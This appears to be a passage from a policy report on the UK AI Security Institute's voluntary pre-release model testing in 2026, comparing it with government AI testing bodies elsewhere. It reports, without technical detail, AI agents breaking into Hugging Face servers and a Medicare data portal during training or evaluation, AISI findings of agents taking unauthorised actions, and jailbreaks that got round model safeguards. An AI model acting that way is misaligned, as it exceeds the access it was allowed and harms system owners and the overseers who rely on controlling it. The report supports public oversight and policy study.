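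The public may also have to wait for findings. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, but published the model's Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026, more than two months after the release. AISI may have run that test after its pre-release testing.

### The Mythos Preview evaluation, April 2026

Ministers say that AISI exists to inform their decisions. Three episodes from 2026 give some idea of how often it changes them.

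In April AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. The government then issued an open letter to businesses, signed by Liz Kendall, the technology secretary at the time, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister. The two ministers urged them to treat cybersecurity as a "board-level priority", according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

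The letter from Kendall and Jarvis is the best-documented effect of AISI's evaluation, because *Computing* presented it as part of the reaction to the findings. But the ministers were repeating earlier calls for senior executives to take responsibility for cyber resilience, so AISI seems to have given them a timely reason to do so and stronger evidence for their advice. The launch of such a capable model might have prompted a similar letter even without AISI's test.

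AISI's findings have had less visible effect on regulation. On 21 April an MP asked the government about the merits of requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied a week later that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and then described AISI's work with companies. His claim about "tangible changes" comes from this answer. The question was about compulsory testing, but he cited the results of voluntary testing and announced no new requirement.

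The effect on business is also hard to establish. After launching the original Mythos model, Anthropic formed Project Glasswing, whose members were later the only organisations allowed to use Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The programme was Anthropic's own, and ITPro linked its timing to the launch rather than to AISI's test. The companies that received the ministers' letter had no duty to respond. The letter shows what ministers asked for, but finding out whether boards spent more on security or repaired their systems faster would take a survey or an audit.

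### The best-practice paper, October 2026

On 22 September 2026 Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, set out the practices and controls that AISI thought developers most urgently needed, and explained how AISI hoped to work with them and others on best practice.

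AISI argued that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI's own tests shortly before a model's release can protect the customers who will use it, but they come too late to prevent harm that the model causes during training or in the developer's internal tests. That July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers during an evaluation, without any customer asking them to. To deal with such risks, AISI would need to influence how companies run their own research, where it has even less authority than over releases.

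In the paper, AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort. AISI has no legal powers, so developers can ignore the paper's recommendations without penalty.

AISI's paper does not appear to have changed Burnham's decision, because he made the commitment first and AISI described the paper as part of delivering it. AISI may have advised him privately before the speech, but the published record shows that the prime minister set the direction and AISI supplied the technical content.

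The October paper could still have a delayed effect. AISI hoped that the best practice it helped to establish "could later inform formal technical standards". Laws and commercial contracts often refer to technical standards, so a voluntary recommendation can become one that a company has to follow. By the end of November, Downing Street had promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion at the G20. AISI had therefore gained a documented role in drafting proposals, but the promise does not show whether any developer changed its practices because of the paper.

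### The letter to the prime minister, November 2026

The clearest public example of AISI advising a prime minister is the letter its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent to Burnham. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November. The four-page letter is dated the next day, and on Monday Burnham quoted it to the Liaison Committee, the group of committee chairs that questions the prime minister.

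That day Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. A cabinet committee is a group of ministers that can take decisions on behalf of the whole cabinet. The AI committee's job is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", so safety is only part of its remit.

The directors' main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. According to The Straits Times, they wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, relaying a Politico report, added their warning that signs of recursive self-improvement might be available only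 after it had begun.

That last warning makes the claim hard to test. If the signs come late, their absence today is not very reassuring, though it doesn't suggest that the process is close. Outsiders also have few ways to check how much of a company's research its AI systems do, so AISI probably relies heavily on what the companies tell it.

ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traced Burnham's comments to AISI's time horizon estimates for cyber tasks. Those estimates are good evidence of rapid progress at hacking but weaker evidence about AI research, which requires different skills, such as choosing which experiments are worth running. Burnham also had NCSC figures showing more AI-assisted attacks reported in November than in the previous six months combined. These figures cover attacks outside the laboratory, but reports can rise because victims have become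 better at recognising or reporting such attacks.

Some of AISI's uncertainty was lost before its warning reached the public. The directors qualified their warning that AI could outpace human control with the words "remain highly uncertain", and Burnham read that qualification to the committee. The Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV changed it to "though is not certain", which suggests much more confidence. Burnham then said, without that qualification, that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

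The letter clearly affected what the prime minister said in public, but its effect on what he did is harder to isolate. A government is unlikely to design a cabinet committee in a day, so either AISI had given Burnham similar advice earlier or he had other reasons for creating the committee. Downing Street attributed his concern to recent conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. A cyber attack had also forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and Burnham thought AI tools had probably enabled it.

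Several other measures in the same announcement had different origins. Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences in response to the attack on the pensions department. The £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services came from an earlier Budget. On the same Monday, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. The Associated Press reported this alongside Burnham's evidence but did not attribute the delay to him or to AISI.

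### Who checks AISI

AISI's closeness to the prime minister helps it get a hearing, but makes it harder for outsiders to separate its judgement from the government's message. Burnham released the directors' letter on the day it supported his call for an international agreement. He could have kept a less convenient letter private. There is no public evidence that he or any other prime minister has suppressed AISI's advice, but outsiders would struggle to find out if one had.

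Parliament can read what AISI publishes, question ministers and invite AISI's staff to give evidence. Written answers reveal little; Narayan's reply in April, for example, ran to three short paragraphs and contained no test results. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a parliamentary committee asked the government, in a letter published by UK Parliament, how confident it was in developers' own safety evaluations, whether it still considered voluntary commitments sufficient, and what rules required companies to report such incidents. AISI's work bears directly on the question about developers' evaluations, but the committee had to ask the government.

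The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee also had difficulty questioning AISI in person. It asked to meet AISI in July 2026 for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. On 7 September its chair, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had finally offered a date, but it fell in the party conference recess, when committee members would be unavailable. Byrne said he expected public institutions to cooperate better with Parliament, and asked for a date in a sitting week and a reply by 15 September.

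AISI's change of department in July and of director in August may partly explain the delay. The move to the Cabinet Office also made accountability less clear. Byrne copied his letter to Narayan, whose ministerial post spanned the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department. More than one committee can therefore claim an interest in AISI, and it is not obvious which should lead scrutiny of its results and spending.

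De Zoete wrote to Byrne that month, and the passages the press quoted concern access to models rather than the delayed meeting. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he told Byrne that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. He wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, and added that AISI was in "daily conversation" with companies including Anthropic. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as writing that AISI's "trusted relationships" allowed it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

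Parliament learned from these passages which of two important models AISI had been able to examine, but not what AISI had found. De Zoete also described AISI's work more carefully than some ministers have, since his phrase "a range of models" does not imply that AISI tests every important model. A committee could have asked him in person which important models AISI had not tested.

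## What voluntary cooperation has and has not secured

By April 2026 AISI had tested over 30 models without legal power to demand access to any of them. Narayan, who gave that total, did not say how many of the tests took place before release, but individual cases show that AISI often gets access before then. Its early access to Anthropic's models dates back at least to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, seven months after AISI's launch. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in August 2024 that the company had worked with AISI on a pre-deployment test of the model, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

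In 2026 AISI had access to several of the most important models before the public did. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to the version of *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* on the Nigerian site News Times. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their release. OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6 Astra before the model's launch in September.

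Ministers or companies chose to announce these successes. To judge how complete AISI's access is, an outsider would also need to know which important models it did not get. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 for testing, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied in a written answer on 14 January that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models being tested.

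### Developers that stayed away

According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported shortly before the July 2024 general election that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before deployment. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to report the developer's reasons. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, said the Bletchley summit had produced an agreement that developers would submit new models.

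The published Bletchley statement contains no promise to hand over models, so the committee was accusing companies of breaking a commitment that outsiders cannot read. This weakens the charge of bad faith, but not the finding that AISI wanted to test some models before release and could not.

Access has improved since then, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all have public agreements to work with the British government or with AISI. But the committee's proposed sanction, embarrassment, works only if ministers are willing to name companies, and Narayan's answer suggests that they are not. Discretion has some merit, because a company that refuses to share one model may agree to share the next if nobody has attacked it in public. But discretion also lets a developer refuse without damaging its reputation.

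Voluntary testing may well miss the models that need it most, because a developer with weak safeguards has less reason to invite AISI in than one that has spent heavily on safeguards. AISI can test an open-weight model without permission once the weights are public, but by then nobody can recall the model.

### The release of Claude Fable 5

Early access gives AISI no say over what the developer does next. In December 2025 Narayan said that the government worked with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used", according to the UK government's press release on the Trends Report. AISI can help find vulnerabilities, but the developer decides which ones to fix and when to launch.

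The most disputed example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 as its first Mythos-class model for the public. According to ITPro, it had new safeguards against misuse and passed high-risk questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. On 16 June a peer told the Lords that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. The peer said some of these weaknesses could let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, yet Anthropic had released the model "regardless". The peer called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient" and asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches.

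The minister replied that AISI had tested both models before launch, and that the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators on protecting themselves. She said many basic precautions would make the new capabilities less effective. On legislation, she said each sector's existing regulators were best placed to deal with the risks. She neither confirmed nor denied that AISI had found the flaws, and did not say what Anthropic had done about them.

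The claim is plausible because AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. For the same reason, it proves less about Anthropic than the word "regardless" suggests. If one successful attack were enough to stop a launch, no developer could launch anything. Nobody in the debate said how long AISI's experts took, how accurate the instructions they extracted were, or whether Anthropic fixed the flaws before the launch, and judging Anthropic's decision would require those details.

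MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee later faced a similar difficulty. Developers assured them that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee also heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Anthropic may have concluded in good faith that Fable 5 was safe enough, but AISI had no pass mark of its own to check that conclusion against.

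On 12 June, four days before the Lords debate, the US Commerce Department issued an order that required Anthropic to cut off foreign users from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No public source connects the order to AISI's findings. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, reportedly alerted American officials to a jailbreak that involved asking the model to read a program's source code, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The weaknesses that the peer said AISI had found concerned dangerous substances instead.

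After the American order, Anthropic suspended both models for all users, including Americans, but suggested that the problem was only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", ITPro reported. If Anthropic was right, the order looks severe, though the company had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw. Anthropic later tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, and Washington lifted the controls.

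If the peer was right, AISI's findings did not prevent the launch. Both models came off the market within two weeks of the launch because of the Commerce Department's letter, and another peer said Anthropic was given less than 90 minutes to comply.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

The June order also showed how little influence Britain had over American decisions about these models. The British government asked for an exemption, and The Next Web reported that the Trump administration refused. On 7 July the Commons science committee warned that the restrictions showed that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

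By then the White House had begun to get involved in launches. In June it asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. In August, CNBC's sources said the administration was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called participation "voluntary", but the sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

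Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that no developer had previously kept a major model from AISI before launch. That seems to conflict with what MPs found in 2024. ITPro made the more cautious claim that AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

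Anthropic did not explain the decision to the press. In its launch announcement, it said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access, including to international partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, but also did not have Mythos 5.1.

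De Zoete acknowledged the gap in his September letter to Byrne's committee but said AISI still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models, Mint reported. At Prime Minister's Questions, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about the withheld model. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He did not address AISI's access in the quoted reply.

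On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The next day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story was carried by Business Standard.

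Washington's security argument has some merit. A model that can find flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed those flaws, and each extra tester is another place it could leak from. The official also gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only three weeks earlier. American testers may have finished with Astra first, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

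LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but this is also uncertain. Politico reported more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far. The model came out more than three weeks before Politico's story, and the press accounts do not give the date of the request. The link is plausible because Anthropic said it was coordinating access with the US government, but it remains an inference.

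LBC also called the request a ban, although Politico described it as a delay. For AISI, a delay could have almost the same effect as a ban, because if a developer launches a model as soon as the American review ends, AISI has no time to test it before release.

### What the government says it recovered

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its position after lobbying by Narayan, according to LBC. In a speech at Imperial College London the next day, Narayan said the government had worked with Washington and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, as The Tribune reported in *Build machines that serve us*. The talks had included a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, also took the announcement to mean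 that pre-release access would continue.

"Retain" implies that AISI never lost its access, but the press reported that Washington had taken it away and then restored it. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access on a wider basis. In its statement after Politico's story, the government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and with companies "including OpenAI and Anthropic". It did not say whether AISI had tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September, two days before the story.

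Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report of the request and the Telegraph's report of the reversal, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. It was certainly longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had released that model on 1 September.

Narayan's evidence of success was also limited. He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. When a reporter pressed him, he offered a prediction, saying he was "very confident" that AISI "will be able to test" the latest generation. He also said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome was.

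Since then, OpenAI at least has kept cooperating. AISI's Zero Energy results of 1 December covered a configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra that ordinary customers do not get. Those results do not show whether Anthropic ever supplied Mythos 5.1.

### What each side can lose

AISI needs the companies more than they need it. Without access to unreleased models, it could still do research and test products after launch, but it would lose the pre-release testing it is known for. Britain has also built much of its AI diplomacy on AISI, including its plan for the G20, so ministers have reasons to keep developers happy and to play down any refusal of access.

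A company that refuses AISI risks bad publicity and the loss of some skilled, free testing. Anthropic faced bad publicity in September. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called its decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. The leader of a political party also raised the matter in Parliament, but none of this obliged Anthropic to change its decision.

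Refusing the White House could hurt a company far more. In June, the US government had shown that it could shut down a company's best product, and by August it reportedly controlled the list of customers for the next one. The Greek news site Enikos, in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, relayed Politico's report that the companies could either keep their models from AISI or risk displeasing the Trump administration. A company may therefore withhold a model from AISI even if it thinks highly of the institute.

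Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects this to get worse. He called the Mythos 5.1 report "just the start of what is to come" and argued that any British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than another two years "is unserious", The Next Web reported. In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a network of foreign institutes that depends on early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Access returned in October, which counts against the most pessimistic version of this forecast. But the same kind of political decision that had interrupted access also restored it, and disputes unrelated to testing could interrupt it again. The lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it stopped regulating online speech as it does.

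Companies could also punish AISI for criticising them, and the timing of the Mythos 5.1 decision gives some reason to suspect this. AISI's August report on unsanctioned actions by agents mostly concerned Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Anthropic left AISI out of the Mythos 5.1 launch within weeks of the report.

The other evidence suggests that Anthropic was not retaliating. AISI also caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions, but OpenAI still gave it GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the US, including ENISA. American policy explains this better than a grudge against AISI does. Even so, AISI's staff must know that a company can shut them out at any time without giving a reason.

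### Whether AISI softens its findings

No public evidence shows that AISI has weakened a finding to protect its access. It has published results that developers would have preferred not to see and named the models involved, including GPT-5.5 when it reported a universal jailbreak and Mythos 5 in the August report. The Next Web counts AISI among "the most direct critics" of how agents behave.

Softened findings would be hard to detect, though. An evaluator could drop a sentence at a developer's request, describe a serious weakness in general terms, or put off a test that was likely to go badly. AISI had a good security reason to leave models' names out of the safeguard results in its Trends Report, but the omission also spared the companies that had done least to protect their models from public criticism. Readers of the report cannot tell how much each consideration mattered.

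Comparing how AISI treats different companies provides a partial check on its independence. AISI does not need cooperation from Z.ai or DeepSeek to test models that anyone can download, and it published specific results for both. Its results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were just as specific, which is mildly reassuring. But those results mostly measured hacking ability, and a high score can make a developer look good by showing how powerful its model is. Reports of broken safeguards or misbehaving agents are a harder test of AISI's independence, and it has published fewer of them by name. If AISI disclosed whether developers can comment on its drafts, and listed the changes it had made at their request, outsiders could judge its independence with much less guesswork.

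The companies have other ties to the British state. Anthropic helps to fund AISI's Alignment Project. In September Onwurah also objected, in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), that Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister on AI, had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while intending to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". Her complaint was about ARIA and does not suggest that anyone at AISI acted improperly, but Clifford's hiring shows that Anthropic can recruit people who know the British government from the inside.

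### Whether compulsion would get better access

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and the rights of creators, argued after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in Britain's protections.

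One argument against compulsion is that AISI already receives a lot without it. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, described the 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary and noted that developers had provided deep access to their systems. A statute would have to define what developers must hand over, and its drafters could not list every prototype or tentative concern that an engineer might mention in a weekly call. Under a legal duty, company lawyers would probably vet each disclosure, and developers might share only what the law required.

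This is a prediction, because Britain has not tried to compel access to frontier models. The closest evidence, from the United States, suggests the opposite. Anthropic offered the US government more early access while trying to get the June export controls lifted, so pressure from a government with real power over the company appears to have produced more access than goodwill had. This is only one case, and the public does not know whether Anthropic was as open with American testers afterwards as it had been with AISI in 2025.

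A legal power to require testing would be most useful against a developer that sells its models in Britain but declines to have them tested, as some may have done in 2024. AISI could then expect, at worst, grudging cooperation instead of none.

It would have helped much less with Mythos 5.1. If American officials tell a company to withhold a model and British law requires it to hand the model over, the company has to defy one of them, and the US government can do it far more damage. Stuart Harvey, the chief executive of Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency "a condition of operating here". But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Britain, so a rule that applied only to models on the British market would not have covered it.

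## Government testing bodies in other countries and their powers

AISI's lack of legal power is normal for a government testing body. Most of the institutes governments have set up since 2023 test models, research better ways to test them, write guidance for developers and share methods with one another. They generally need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model.

The table compares ten of these bodies. "None" applies only to the testing body; another part of the same government may hold powers that it lacks. A dash means the position is unclear.

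| Body | Host | Budget | Access to unreleased models | Legal powers | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Cabinet Office | About £66 million a year | Yes, by voluntary agreement | None | No |
| US: CAISI | Department of Commerce | $10 million a year | Yes, by voluntary agreement | None | No |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | – | No routine testing before release | Can demand documents and access; the Commission can fine | Not in advance, but the Commission can restrict a model on the EU market |
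| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million over four years | – | None | No |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | – | – | None | No |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 10–20 billion won a year (planned) | – | None | No |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year | – | None | No |
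| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | – | None | No |
| France: INESIA | Prime minister's office and economy ministry | – | – | None | No |
| India: AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Possibly 200 million rupees to start | – | None | No |

The budgets cover different periods and activities, but AISI's is by far the largest of the published figures.

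### The American center

The American center does the work most similar to AISI's. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. In August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that the center's main role was largely the same, since it would still evaluate models, make voluntary agreements with companies and help write voluntary standards.

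Its stated purpose did change. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the center, beginning with the spread of AI through the American economy. The others were encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Tests for dangerous capabilities could fit under secure deployment, but NIST did not list them separately.

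The center's latest name, abbreviated to CAISSI, followed an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These duties could conflict, because evidence that an American model is dangerous would help a foreign government argue for regulating it.

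CAISI has had good access all the same. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, as they do for AISI. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part, which may help to explain how a center with one-eighth of AISI's budget completes so many evaluations. (AISI's total of over 30 by April counts models, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

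MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that the administration had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect its own priorities. Both companies had agreed to testing under the previous president, so voluntary agreements can change with the government as well as with the company.

### The June 2026 executive order

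Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created a second route for the US government to get access to unreleased models. It gave officials 60 days to design a secret benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

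Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. This limited release may come well before the public launch. The arrangement gives the US government access first, which the White House also wanted when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American testers had finished.

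The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not meet the threshold, so testing it before release would still depend on CAISI's agreements.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises technology companies, warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected practice once enough companies join, and that those who stay out may face informal pressure. Within about two months, CNBC's sources were disputing the White House's claim that participation was voluntary.

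Developers may also learn little from the process. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), says that the government has to share its assessments only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for responding, and that developers have little scope to challenge a designation. AISI told OpenAI far more when they worked together in 2025.

*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the administration had settled the details of the tests by 3 August, but that a White House official did not immediately say what it would measure or how it would report results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration had still not released the framework in September. Outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests are without knowing the procedure. Keeping the questions secret is reasonable, since a developer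 could train a model to answer them, but that does not justify withholding the procedure.

CAISI has no power of its own to stop a release, but the US government can do so by other means. In June, the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, issued an order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls.

### CAISI's independence

CAISI's position weakened during 2026. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and its next director resigned after a few months. In November it had only an acting director, who was also running NIST. In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

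Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

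AISI is also close to its head of government, but that relationship is public, and AISI has kept publishing its results. The stronger reasons for concern about CAISI are that it stopped publishing test reports and that its new reporting line was informal. Both make it harder for outsiders to notice if someone changes a finding.

CAISI still publishes some guidance. In October it joined the NSA and CISA, the American cyber defence agency, in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing. The steps include stopping the behaviour, confirming that the agent is contained before work resumes, and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

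That month its partner Scale AI, a data company, also published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the best answered roughly 67% correctly, and that models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. These results are useful evidence about the models, but they came from a company and do not replace the center's own reports.

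### The EU AI Office

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the EU AI Office can compel developers to cooperate. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

The AI Office would normally begin a case by requesting documents. If these do not show whether the provider has complied, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model for either kind of evaluation. It can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate risks to the EU as a whole. If it finds a serious risk of this kind, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it.

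The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Refusing access for an evaluation is itself grounds for a fine.

The AI Office's powers mostly apply once a model is on the market. A provider does not need the Office's approval to launch, and the Office does not test each model beforehand. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and the Office can check whether they have done so.

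These powers, like a British rule limited to the home market, would have been little help with Mythos 5.1. A developer could avoid an evaluation by keeping a model out of Europe, though it would lose its European customers.

The Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months by the start of December, and no well-known case yet shows how it would use them against a developer that resisted. ENISA's long wait for Mythos 5 is weak evidence of how the Commission would act, because ENISA does not have the AI Office's powers.

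The EU's AI Office both evaluates models and regulates the companies that make them, while Britain keeps these jobs separate. It does not certify general-purpose models as safe. A provider passes an inspection by satisfying the Commission that it follows the rules, and the next version of its model may need another check.

### Australia's proposed regulator

Australia set up an advisory body like AISI and decided within a year that it wanted more than an advisory body. The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. Its budget works out at about A$7.5 million a year. In May 2026 the institute signed a memorandum with AISI to share information on frontier capabilities and best practice in evaluation, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The agreement also made staff exchanges possible.

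In July Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced national standards for AI in his government's *AI in Australia's interests*. A new Office of AI in his department would draft them, and the government expected to bring a bill to parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Early coverage was mainly about data centres' energy use and payment for Australian artists and writers.

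An accident then made safety a higher priority. In June an OpenAI agent had broken into an old data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and reached non-public files. The model was a prototype still in training. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not warn the government until September, and then wrote to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day. Albanese said the direct consequences were minor but called the incident unacceptable.

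On 10 November his government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections and propose a regulator to enforce them. Companies that develop frontier AI and want to operate in Australia would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of those models
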